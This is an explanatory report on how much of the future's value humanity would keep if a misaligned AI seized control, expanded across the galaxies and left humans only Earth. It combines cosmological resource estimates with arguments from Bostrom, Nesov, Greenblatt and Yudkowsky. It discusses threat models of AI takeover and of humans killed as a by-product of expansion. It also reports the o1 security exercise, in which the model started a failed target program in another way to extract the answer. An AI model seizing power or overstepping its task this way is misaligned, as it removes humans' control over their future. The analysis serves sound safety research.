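# How much of the future's value humanity would keep if a misaligned AI took space and left it Earth

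## What does it mean to keep a share of the future's value?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its builders did not intend and would not accept. Most writing on misaligned AI is about the danger that such a system becomes far more capable than people, takes control of the world and kills everyone. Less has been written about what happens if it takes control but lets people live. In one version, the AI expands to other stars and then to other galaxies, while humans stay on Earth. They may live very well there, but they do so at the AI's discretion and have no say over anything beyond Earth, and the arrangement is permanent.

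We call this outcome custody, and we call the matter, energy and space the AI leaves to humans their reservation. The reservation might be part of Earth, all of Earth, or something much larger. The question is how much of the long-run value humanity could have achieved survives under custody.

Custody is worth taking seriously mainly because it would require so little of the AI. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and would use well below a billionth of long-run cosmic resources. An AI that cared even faintly about humans might accept that. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to how people would probably treat an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. They would not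 let it die out if saving it took trivial resources and was completely safe. A commenter replied that the balance is fragile, since slightly less regard leads to extinction and slightly more leads to real power-sharing. That may well be right, but it affects how likely custody is rather than how much it would be worth.

Permanence is easier to justify. The essay points out that an AI able to keep its own values and those of its descendants from drifting could maintain the same arrangement indefinitely. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* warns that building ever more capable and numerous systems without progress on alignment could end in permanent human disempowerment. Some authors also use that phrase for extinction, which is Dung's example in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. This report has to distinguish disempowerment from extinction because the difference in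 value between them is part of what it needs to measure.

How much of the future's resources humanity keeps depends largely on who controls the early expansion into space. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the initial periods of settlement will capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, and that with AI driving industrial growth, these periods could begin within years or decades. Humans could not easily make up the loss later with better technology. According to the LessWrong essay, a superintelligence would probably reach the limits of technology well before it filled the reachable universe, which is the billions of galaxies that a civilisation leaving Earth now could ever get to. After that, the only constraints would be matter, the speed of light and cosmic expansion. One star's worth of matter supports only so much computation, so minds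 limited to it could never grow to match the strongest AIs. In the very distant future, as energy ran out, their civilisation would have to shrink or stop.

### Bostrom's argument about waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives humanity loses while space stays empty. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer around each star, of a kind engineers have at least outlined, might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. Together, the computers could run 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If each life lasts roughly a century, that is 10^38 lives per century, or about 10^29 potential lives lost for each second of delay. Readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person can use his more cautious figure of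 more than 10^13 potential lives per second, which assumes ten billion biological humans around an average star.

Counting lost lives as lost value requires three premises. The lives must be worth living, which Bostrom regards as a weak assumption about a civilisation that advanced. The evaluation must be aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other happy people exist. It also must not discount welfare for coming later. Bostrom allows some departure from these premises. For example, a view that also values diversity will reach a similar verdict as long as some significant component of the good is still aggregative. The aggregative premise matters most when an AI takes space and leaves humanity Earth, since someone who rejects it altogether may see little loss in a future that never leaves one planet.

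All this looks like an argument for hurrying. Bostrom thinks that is the wrong lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect lasts years or decades, so what matters is whether humanity ever gets to use the resources at all. He reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The arithmetic is presumably simple: if the usable period runs to a billion years or more, ten million years is at most one percent of it. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia-style entry, makes the same comparison for a single decade. Ten years of delay forfeit maybe a billionth of attainable value, while a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over those years costs a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much. (The cheapness of delay also explains Redwood Research's estimate.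 An AI with billions of years ahead of it gives up almost nothing by losing a month for the sake of humans.)

The loss is less clear on person-affecting views, which hold that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or who will come to exist. Bostrom says that, on such a view, sudden extinction is bad because it would cut about 40 years from each of the six billion lives under way when he wrote, a disaster roughly as large as world poverty or disease. An AI that took space but left people safe on Earth would avoid even that. How much those people would still lose depends on how much they could benefit from astronomical resources. Extra wealth today adds little to a life once basic needs are met, but Bostrom sees no clear reason why the benefits of longer life and greater mental powers should diminish in the same way. If they do not, even the people left safe on Earth would lose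 an enormous amount.

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost through delay. According to the EA Forum entry, later writers typically use it to mean the value lost if expansion fails or is flawed, as when the researcher Carl Shulman writes of the waste that would follow if an asteroid wiped humanity out. The entry suggests calling this second idea "astronomical stakes". Custody is a case of flawed expansion. Bostrom's paper opens with an image of suns heating empty rooms. Under custody the AI would be using the suns' energy, and whether any of it is wasted depends on what the AI does with it.

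### Survival with a lost potential

In 2003 Bostrom defined existential risk to include both extinction and outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. His 2013 definition keeps both parts, as Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, refers only to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't mention extinction separately because a species that has died out has also lost its potential.

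Greaves counts some outcomes with survivors as catastrophes because they would reduce total welfare about as much as extinction would. Her examples include a nuclear war that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Like extinction, such events would do great damage when they struck, but most of the loss would come in the ages afterwards.

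Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, and custody doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. He describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A thriving Earth under an indifferent AI would not have collapsed, and the people living there might not find it terrible, but it could still fall drastically short of what was possible.

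The discussion of the LessWrong post *Low p x risk as the bailey for low p doom* centers on this case. One side holds that leaving humanity the Solar System, out of some 4 billion reachable galaxies, may not deserve the word "doom" but clearly meets Bostrom's definition of existential risk. A respondent found it absurd to group the loss of resources that nobody has or counts on now with the violent death of everyone alive. Another post, *Levels of Doom*, separates eutopia, disempowerment and extinction, but a scale is still needed to show whether disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction or nearly as good as eutopia.

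### The share kept

Write V for the value of an outcome. The share kept under custody is then

share kept = (V(custody) − V(extinction)) / (V(best feasible future) − V(extinction))

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale on which extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A best feasible future is one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. The value of custody on this scale is therefore the share of the future's value that humanity would keep.

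The formula measures relative loss, which people sometimes confuse with absolute loss. A reader of the forum survey *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been* asked which of the two the question was about, noting that 0.1 percent of something close to infinite is still close to infinite. The question was about a large relative change. By that measure, keeping only a tiny share of an astronomical total is a near-total loss, even if that share is more value than the world has ever contained.

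The formula subtracts the value of extinction from both the numerator and the denominator, so nobody has to agree on where a scale of value has its true zero. Dividing removes the units, just as the ratio of two temperature differences is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Greaves similarly defines the value of humanity's future as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, and expresses losses as fractions of that. She measures losses against the future that one should expect, whereas the formula above uses the best feasible future, so the two approaches give different numbers.

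Moorhouse and MacAskill define quantities of value through choices between gambles. Suppose the choice is between custody for certain and a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth p. The share of value kept under custody is the p at which custody and the gamble are equally good. A share of 0.1 therefore means that custody is as good as a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction; if the 10 percent rose to 11, the gamble would be better. This method requires a moral view that can rank any two uncertain prospects and whose rankings obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Some views don't meet these requirements, though Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many non-consequentialist views do.

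Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a "common-sense utopia", a free, peaceful and happy society of a hundred billion people that stays within roughly one solar system. That is about as good as a small reservation could get. In their worked example, it scores 0.0001 on a view that sets no upper limit on value and 0.8 on views that do. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on the view chosen. Someone who holds the first view should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for any chance above one in ten thousand of the best feasible future, even if the alternative is extinction. Most people will recoil from that gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that the low valuation of such futures is not intuitively obvious. The low score does not imply that people in these futures have poor lives, since their lives can be wonderful even if the share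 of value kept is minute.

The share can also fall below zero, if custody is worse than extinction. The gamble reading shows why custody has to be strictly permanent. Greaves describes a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a chance of around 1 percent that somebody overthrows it. If custody had a similar chance of giving way to the best feasible future, that chance alone would add about 0.01 to its expected value. On a view that ties value closely to resources, this would be far more than the value of the whole Earth.

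### Two sources of value

Under custody, value can come from two places: what humans do with the reservation, and what the AI does with the rest. With extinction at zero, the share kept is

share kept = value of the humans' use of the reservation + value of the AI's use of everything else

with both terms on the same scale from 0 to 1. Strictly, the two add up only if each parcel of resources contributes to the total independently of the others. That holds on a linear view, where achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used. On a bounded view, where value approaches an upper limit, whatever one term has already achieved leaves less for the other to add.

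The second term need not be zero just because the AI is misaligned, since goals that nobody intended might still produce something good. Greaves observes that even if an AI without feelings took over and humanity died out, the result need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI created large numbers of beings with high welfare. Ord leaves room for this too. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of other animals, successors to *Homo sapiens* or creatures elsewhere in the cosmos. The term could also be negative, if the AI filled space with suffering.

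The second term, the value of the AI's own projects, would be much the same if the AI had killed everyone, because leaving Earth to humanity hardly changes what the AI can do with billions of galaxies. Sparing humanity therefore adds value almost entirely through the first term, the value of the reservation, even where the second term is far larger. If the reservation contributed 10^-10 of the value of the best feasible future and the AI's projects contributed 0.01, custody would keep about one percent of that value, and human survival would account for a hundred-millionth of that one percent.

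Published estimates of the share humanity would keep range from one part in 10^22 or less to more than half. The lowest assume that value grows in proportion to resources and that the AI's projects have no value. Most of the highest assume that a single flourishing world already achieves most of the value possible.

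## How small a part of the reachable universe is Earth?

The lowest estimates of the share of value humanity would keep start from a physical ratio, which is Earth's resources divided by all the resources a civilisation leaving Earth now could ever reach. The reachable total is finite, even if space is infinite. It depends on how fast ships can travel, and nobody knows it to much better than a factor of ten. Earth is a tiny fraction of the total on any of these figures, but the size of that fraction varies by several powers of ten.

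### Why most galaxies are out of reach

Galaxies are moving apart because the space between them is stretching, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. In the late 1990s astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating. They call whatever drives the acceleration dark energy, and the standard cosmological model treats it as a property of space that doesn't thin out as space grows. On that model, the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Gravity holds the galaxies within a group together. The Milky Way's group, the Local Group, has 55 members.

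Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how far a traveller who sets off today could get. It helps to picture a map that shows every galaxy where it is now. A light signal leaving Earth crosses about one light year of the map in its first year. As space stretches, each further light year of travel corresponds to a smaller distance on the map, so the signal passes galaxies more and more slowly. Suppose that distances doubled every 12 billion years from now on. The signal would then cover half as much of the map in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. It would travel for ever, but its total progress would have a limit:

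∫ 2^(−t/12) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = 12 / ln 2 ≈ 17.3 billion light years

Space is currently expanding slightly faster than this in proportion to its size, so the actual limit is a little lower, about 16.5 billion light years. Nothing that leaves Earth today will ever reach a galaxy that is now farther away. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon, and Ord calls the region inside it the affectable universe. That region contains less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can currently observe.

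Other calculations agree closely. Gott, Jurić and colleagues, in *A Map of the Universe*, put the limit at 4,740 megaparsecs, or about 15.5 billion light years, using slightly different measurements of the expansion. Their sphere differs in volume from Ord's by only about 20 percent. Davis (2026), in *The Expanding Universe*, notes that very deep telescope images, such as the Hubble Deep Field, mostly show galaxies already beyond the horizon. Astronomers can still see them because the light in those images left billions of years ago, when the galaxies were much closer.

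The limit of 16.5 billion light years applies to light. A ship that holds a constant fraction of light speed can cover the same fraction of that distance. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a civilisation travelling at half the speed of light could reach an eighth of the affectable universe, and one travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach a thousandth.

Holding a constant speed is also hard, because the expansion of space slows anything that coasts. Ord estimates that relying on this effect for braking could cut the reachable distance by as much as half. Ships could instead travel in stages. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, assumes that each newly settled galaxy launches ships to its neighbours, so the frontier advances at a steady speed.

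Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, considers a rocket that keeps accelerating as strongly as gravity pulls at Earth's surface. Because time runs slowly aboard a ship near light speed, the crew could cover 99 percent of the maximum distance in about a century of their own time, roughly a long human lifetime, while billions of years passed on Earth. Olson doubts that anyone would send human bodies, since a ship could carry the information needed to rebuild bodies or minds on arrival.

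Most of these journeys are one-way. A ship can return, or send a message home, only from within half the maximum distance. Olson shows that if the frontier advances at close to light speed, no signal can reach home from seven-eighths of the territory it eventually covers. Ord counts around 2 billion galaxies close enough for a message to come back. Someone who cares only about benefits to people on Earth should therefore compare Earth with those 2 billion galaxies at most, which raises Earth's share about tenfold. If flourishing matters wherever it happens, the more distant galaxies count in full.

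### How many galaxies and stars?

Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. He multiplies its volume by an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies for each cube of space a million light years across. The result is 17.5 billion, which he rounds up to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The number of reachable galaxies depends partly on which ones are counted. Galaxies vary enormously in size, and Ord notes that astronomers may find many more small, faint ones. That would raise the count but lower the average size. Counting only large galaxies gives a much lower number. According to Gott and colleagues, galaxies brighter than a standard threshold, which the Milky Way slightly exceeds, lie 4.1 megaparsecs apart on average. At that spacing, Gott and colleagues' reachable sphere holds about 6.5 billion of these galaxies.

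The online discussion of existential risk in the previous section put the number of reachable galaxies at 4 billion. A stricter threshold could produce that number, and so could slower ships, since the count falls from 20 billion to 4 billion at just under 60 percent of light speed. Coasting could also lower the count that far, since halving the distance ships can reach leaves 2.5 billion.

Stars are a better measure of resources, but their number is less certain. Ord gives a range of 10^21 to 10^23 stars, with an average mass half that of the Sun. Gott and colleagues estimate that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. They infer from the Milky Way's light and its roughly 200 billion stars that an average star emits about a twentieth as much blue light as the Sun. Applying that ratio to the light of all galaxies gives at least 2.6 × 10^9 stars per cubic megaparsec,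 which they raise to 5 × 10^9 because some types of galaxy have more stars for the same amount of light. They then multiply this density by the volume of the sphere the signals can reach, about 4.5 × 10^11 cubic megaparsecs.

Bostrom has suggested a lower range of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars. Slower travel alone could explain the difference. At a fifth of light speed, an estimate of 10^21 reachable stars falls to 8 × 10^18.

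The estimates below start from 10^22 Sun-like stars, a round figure in the middle of Ord's range, and then correct for the fact that this is probably too high. Ord puts the mass of everything in the affectable universe at around 10^53 kilograms, counting energy as mass. Ordinary matter, which makes up stars, planets and gas, accounts for about 5 percent of that, or 5 × 10^51 kilograms. But 10^22 stars of half the Sun's mass would weigh 10^52 kilograms, twice as much as all the ordinary matter. The true number of stars is perhaps closer to 10^21.

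### Earth's share of the energy

Sunlight spreads out over a sphere, and Earth catches only the part that falls on its own disc. With R for Earth's radius of 6,378 kilometres and d for its distance from the Sun, about 149.6 million kilometres, the fraction it intercepts is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

That is about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Dividing by 10^22 gives Earth's share of the light of 10^22 Suns:

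4.5 × 10^-10 / 10^22 = 4.5 × 10^-32

But most stars are much dimmer than the Sun. Ord estimates the combined starlight of the affectable universe at 4 × 10^46 watts and the Sun's output at 4 × 10^26 watts, so the reachable stars together shine about as brightly as 10^20 Suns, a hundred times less than the round figure implies. The numbers from Gott and colleagues give roughly the same total, since 2 × 10^21 stars at a twentieth of the Sun's brightness also make 10^20 Suns. On this basis, Earth's share is 4.5 × 10^-30.

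Even this tiny share is far more than people use today. Ord estimates that humanity currently uses about 12 trillion watts of power, roughly one ten-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth. Humanity could therefore still grow a lot by present standards if it kept only Earth.

### Earth's share of the matter

Earth has a mass of 6 × 10^24 kilograms and the Sun 2 × 10^30, a ratio of 3 × 10^-6. Against 10^22 Suns, Earth's share is therefore

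3 × 10^-6 / 10^22 = 3 × 10^-28

This share is about 6,700 times larger than the share of energy, because Earth contains a much larger fraction of the solar system's mass than it receives of the Sun's light. It is also more of an upper limit than an estimate of what people would use, because most of Earth's mass is in its mantle and core, which people can't take apart while living on the surface.

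Earth's share depends on which matter a civilisation could use. About 69 percent of Ord's 10^53 kilograms is dark energy, leaving roughly 3 × 10^52 kilograms of matter. Ord reports that 98 percent of this matter is dark matter and the very thin gas between galaxies. Nobody knows how to use dark matter, and the gas may be too spread out to collect. If neither is usable, about 6 × 10^50 kilograms remain, mostly in stars, burnt-out stars and the gas inside galaxies. Earth's mass is about 10^-26 of that.

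If an advanced civilisation could also gather the gas between galaxies, Earth's share would fall to about 10^-27. Including dark matter would lower it to 2 × 10^-28, close to the first estimate. The match is a coincidence, because the 10^22 Suns in that estimate is far too much mass for the stars alone but about right for all matter.

### Earth's share of the time

Comparing Earth with the rest of the universe in watts assumes that both will last equally long. Earth will probably remain habitable for only about another billion years, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. The smallest stars give out little light at any moment, but they burn for trillions of years, so their total output is large. New stars will keep forming for at least a trillion years.

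Total energy is therefore a fairer comparison than power. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1.8 × 10^17 watts, or 6 × 10^33 joules over a billion years. According to Ord, stars will turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light. For 6 × 10^50 kilograms, that limits all future starlight to about 5 × 10^64 joules. Earth's share is about 10^-31 or slightly more, a few dozen times smaller than its share of present starlight. If people shaded the planet or moved it outwards as the Sun brightened, they might stay until the Sun died in about five billion years and get five times as much energy.

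A civilisation might also get far more energy from matter than stars release by shining. Matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as light, dozens of times what starlight yields. Using the same 6 × 10^50 kilograms this way would give about 3 × 10^66 joules, and a billion years of sunlight on Earth would be 2 × 10^-33 of that. Including the gas between galaxies would lower Earth's share by roughly another factor of ten. Ord calls such totals upper bounds because the engineering may never work.

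A second advantage of stored matter over sunlight is that its owner can choose when to use it. Computing may become far more efficient once the universe is colder, but people who live on the sunlight that reaches their planet each day can't wait for that.

### The shares side by side

The table gives shares for Earth and some larger reservations. The third column compares each with 10^22 Suns. The fourth uses the lower totals, 4 × 10^46 watts for light and 6 × 10^50 kilograms for mass. All the light figures are for present starlight and don't account for how long it lasts.

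| What humans keep | Measured by | Share of 10^22 Suns | Share of the lower totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | light | 4.5 × 10^-32 | 4.5 × 10^-30 |
| All of Earth's mass | mass | 3 × 10^-28 | 10^-26 |
| The whole Sun | light | 10^-22 | 10^-20 |
| The solar system | mass | 10^-22 | 3 × 10^-21 |
| The Milky Way | light | 10^-11 | 10^-9 |

The share varies much more between rows than between the two columns. Going from Earth's sunlight to all of the Sun's multiplies it by two billion. The planets add almost nothing to the Sun's mass, so keeping the whole solar system is physically much the same as keeping the Sun. Going from the Sun to the Milky Way multiplies the share by another hundred billion. With differences of this size in mind, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a civilisation flourishing across a whole galaxy could achieve billions of times as much value as one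 that never left the solar system.

The Milky Way is much brighter than the average galaxy, so its share of the light is larger than its share of the number of galaxies. As one galaxy out of 20 billion, it makes up 5 × 10^-11 of the number, but it produces 10^-9 of the light if we use the lower total for light.

Slower travel would raise every share in the table, because a civilisation could reach less of the universe. At a tenth of light speed, each share would be a thousand times larger, and Earth's mass would be up to 10^-23 of the reachable mass. The shares would also be larger if rival civilisations had already claimed some of the galaxies.

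A mistake about dark energy could have a bigger effect. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 in the standard model. Davis reports recent hints, from exploding stars and the spacing of galaxies, that dark energy may change over time. A value of w slightly above −1 would weaken the acceleration and move the horizon outwards. In Heyl's calculations, w = −0.6 would put most of the universe that astronomers can now see within reach, and Earth's share would fall by about a factor of ten. If w were above −1/3, there would be no horizon limiting what we could reach.

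Even then, Ord argues, a civilisation's usable resources would probably be finite, because most matter may have decayed by the time ships reached the farthest galaxies, and other civilisations would eventually block the way. A value of w below −1 would be worse for everyone, because space would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms. Ord's paper gives measurements of w within about 10 percent of −1, so any difference from −1 is unlikely to make the table badly wrong.

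### What a year's delay costs

The reachable universe is shrinking. For every year that a civilisation waits, the radius it can reach falls by about one light year out of 16.5 billion. A small change in radius changes the volume by three times the same proportion, so the yearly loss is

3 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

or roughly one part in 5 billion. Ord translates this into about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second.

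Those losses are enormous in absolute terms but a tiny fraction of the whole. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and 100 million years about 2 percent. The loss becomes serious after a billion years, at about 20 percent, and reaches about 80 percent by 10 billion years. After roughly 150 billion years, nothing outside the Local Group is reachable. The percentages are almost the same for any travel speed above 2 percent of light speed, except at the very end.

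Ord concludes that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, or the quality of what people did in each galaxy, by as little as one part in 5 billion. This assumes that the starlight lost during that year doesn't matter much. A star like the Sun gives off about a ten-billionth of its lifetime's light each year, so if starlight were the only source of energy, the loss from waiting could be up to 50% larger. Much less starlight would be lost, as a share of the total, from small stars that last for trillions of years.

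Earth's raw material is also worth very little compared with what an AI would lose by delaying its expansion. An AI expanding at close to light speed loses about 6 × 10^-18 of the reachable universe for every second it waits. At that rate, giving up all of Earth's mass is equivalent to a delay of between 50 trillionths of a second and two billionths of a second, depending on which column of the table one uses. Giving up the whole Sun is equivalent to a delay of less than two thousandths of a second. Redwood Research thinks sparing humanity would probably slow the AI down by about a month at most. With a month's delay, the AI would lose at least a billion times as much as it would by giving up the Sun.

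## How much might an AI leave to humans?

Assuming slower ships or a different number of stars can change the estimate of Earth's share of the reachable universe by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. How much the AI leaves to humans matters far more. Humanity's share would be more than thirty powers of ten larger if the AI handed over millions of galaxies than if it only kept human bodies alive.

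### Fixed and proportional gifts

Earth and the sunlight that falls on it would be a fixed gift, so its share of the total would shrink as the AI expanded. A proportional gift would be a fraction of everything the AI acquires, and even a tiny fraction could be vast. One billionth of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies is 20 galaxies. Their stars emit more than 10^20 times as much light as Earth receives from the Sun, and the galaxies have about 10^17 or 10^18 times Earth's mass.

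The table compares some possible gifts. For the fixed gifts, it uses the previous section's lower total for starlight, 4 × 10^46 watts.

| What the AI leaves | Kind of gift | Share of reachable resources |
|---|---|---|
| Power for eight billion human bodies | fixed | 2 × 10^-35 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | fixed | 4.5 × 10^-30 |
| The whole Sun | fixed | 10^-20 |
| A trillionth of everything | proportional | 10^-12 (a fiftieth of an average galaxy) |
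| A billionth of everything | proportional | 10^-9 (20 galaxies) |
| A thousandth of everything | proportional | 10^-3 (20 million galaxies) |

The first row comes from *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He estimates that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. That is less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight Earth receives. An AI that cared only about keeping people alive could therefore take most of Earth as well as space.

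Humans can also receive much less than the AI gives up for them. Ryan Greenblatt, in his Redwood Research notes on fatalities, attributes nearly all of what the AI loses by sparing humanity to delay. At Ord's rate of about three galaxies a year, a month's delay would let roughly a quarter of a galaxy drift out of everyone's reach, while humans would still have only a planet. Greenblatt thinks that building mostly in space, so that Earth's environment survives, would delay expansion by less than three years and probably less than one. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their brains) might take a trillionth of the AI's resources or less.

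In an average over what an AI might leave to humans, even a remote chance of a proportional gift outweighs the certainty of keeping Earth, because proportional gifts are so much larger. A one-in-a-million chance of a billionth of the universe is an expected share of 10^-15, at least a hundred billion times Earth's share by mass. This average therefore depends mostly on how likely a proportional gift is.

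### Why an AI might spare humanity

The LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that humans could survive. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a by-product of people getting something useful from them. A technologically mature AI would need nothing from humans, so it would have no such reason to mistreat them. It would spare them if it had even slight regard for them, which it might pick up from training on human writing or from partly successful attempts at alignment. With superintelligent help, humans could then live about as well as their resources allowed.

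But Nesov expects those resources to be a very small share of the total. An AI that cares slightly about humans has no reason to weigh their interests equally with its own, and matter is scarce even for a superintelligence. He guesses that humanity has perhaps a 2 percent chance of getting a significant part of the reachable universe, a 20 percent chance of extinction, and a 1 percent chance of a future that goes against what humans would want in some worse way. That leaves about 77 percent for a comfortable but permanent loss of power. Nesov also doubts that the reservation has to be a place. It could be a share of the AI's computing, spread across many galaxies, with no direct access to the physical world.

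Greenblatt asks the narrower question of how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs will have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motive won't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, rival AIs might be racing each other and unable to stop for humans, or an AI might never get round to such a small priority, as human organisations often don't. A stronger motive would overcome most of these problems, and he gives a 30 percent chance that the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping humans alive. After allowing for that, he puts the risk of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 percent. Adding the risks from killings during the takeover and from AIs that actively want humans dead brings the total to about 25 percent,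 with around half of all people dying in expectation.

These are guesses from notes that Greenblatt calls low-effort, and they don't directly estimate how much the survivors would get. Some of the people he counts as survivors would live in shelters or as uploads. He counts forced uploading as death only if the person would still object to it after reflection.

Greenblatt's case rests partly on trade with parties other than humans. The AI might meet aliens who care about humanity and would offer something in return for its having been kept alive. Or the AI might engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had struck a bargain. Greenblatt later put the chance that trade would justify using a ten-billionth of resources on human survival at about 75 percent, provided the AI cares about such trade and nobody offers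 more for something else. He put the chance that the AI would care that much for its own reasons at only 35 percent.

A commenter thought the figure for trade far too high. Some buyers might prefer humans in storage to a population that had developed for millions of years in poor conditions, and others might want a pleasant zoo. Stored copies would also appeal to the widest range of buyers, since an AI could rebuild the people later. Greenblatt answered that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that humans consider as bad as death. Even if he is right, a buyer who only wants humans to survive has no reason to buy them more than a small reservation, so humans would get twenty galaxies only if a buyer cared how much they have.

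### The dispute over Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay disputes the claim, made by some people who favour faster AI development, that Earth is safe because the solar system is large enough for a superintelligence to get everything it needs elsewhere. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would take away 4.5 × 10^-10 of its energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and a stranger can't count on getting $77 from him. Similarly, an AI with no interest in preserving Earth would have no reason to give up even this small fraction of its energy.

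Yudkowsky also doesn't think that humans could trade their labour for the sunlight. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but that result assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that human labour would be worth more to an AI than what the AI could make with the land and light that humans need. After cars arrived, for example, many horses were sent to glue factories because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

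Yudkowsky argues that if an AI were content with a few gigawatts, the company that made it would regard it as a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. When OpenAI tested its o1 model on a computer-security exercise, the program that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start, so o1 found another way to start it and made it output the answer. Yudkowsky adds that Earth is safe only if no superintelligence wants all the sunlight.

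People on Earth would notice little until the swarm of collectors was nearly complete. If the swarm doubled in size at regular intervals, it would block less than 1 percent of the Sun's light seven doublings before it was complete, and half of the light would disappear in the last doubling. Earth might not freeze, because the collectors would have to shed the energy they used as heat. If they radiated it evenly from where they were, Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but it would arrive as infrared. Plants can't use infrared, so nearly all life that depends on photosynthesis would die.

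Leaving a gap for Earth is harder than the tiny fraction of sunlight it receives suggests. The Sun is much wider than Earth, so a collector can cast a partial shadow on Earth without being directly between their centres. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across, nearly 70 times Earth's width. Collectors farther out could catch the light that came through the gap and missed Earth, which would keep the loss close to Yudkowsky's figure. But the gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit while the collectors moved at a different speed, so the AI would have to steer them for as long as the swarm existed.

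An AI might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* raises the possibility that a future civilisation would take the Sun apart, since stars turn so little of their mass into energy. A commenter replied that most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies, and that any decent government would respect this. But here a misaligned AI would make the decision, not such a government. If it wanted the Sun's matter, leaving Earth its natural sunlight would mean giving up a whole star, although lighting Earth artificially would take far fewer resources.

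Nobody in this dispute thinks an indifferent AI would spare Earth. Nesov says his argument fails unless the AI has some minimal regard for humans, and Greenblatt expects an AI with no motive to spare people to kill them, probably as a by-product of its expansion. A reader of the forum copy, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, also accepted that superintelligences that don't care about us wouldn't spare Earth. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that cared could keep everyone alive on much less than Earth's sunlight, but he objects that nobody knows how to make it care.

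When a commenter put the billionaire comparison to Nesov, he answered that billionaires turn down most requests because there are too many similar ones to pay for. Humanity is a single cause, and an unusually prominent one, at least for a mind trained on human writing. The commenter wondered whether humanity would matter more to a superintelligence than one stranger matters to a billionaire. Nesov conceded that the small amount of resources needed helps only up to a point. That seems right, and it leaves open how much an AI would care about humanity. Arnault's indifference to a stranger who wants $77 is weak evidence about what an AI would pick up from its training.

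### How far slight regard would go

One of Greenblatt's commenters argued that even an AI that cares a little about humans might not save anyone. If preserving Earth meant giving up a galaxy, the AI would have to compare Earth with everything else it could do with a hundred billion stars. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of her budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that slightly liked having humans around could still choose the galaxy.

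Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, where the AI would spend some fraction of its resources on humans however rich it becomes. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would refuse to kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The commenter accepted that people often behave like this but doubted that AIs trained by reinforcement learning would. Another objection was that the AI might care about an enormous number of other things as much as it cares about humans, and so couldn't give a billionth of its resources to each.

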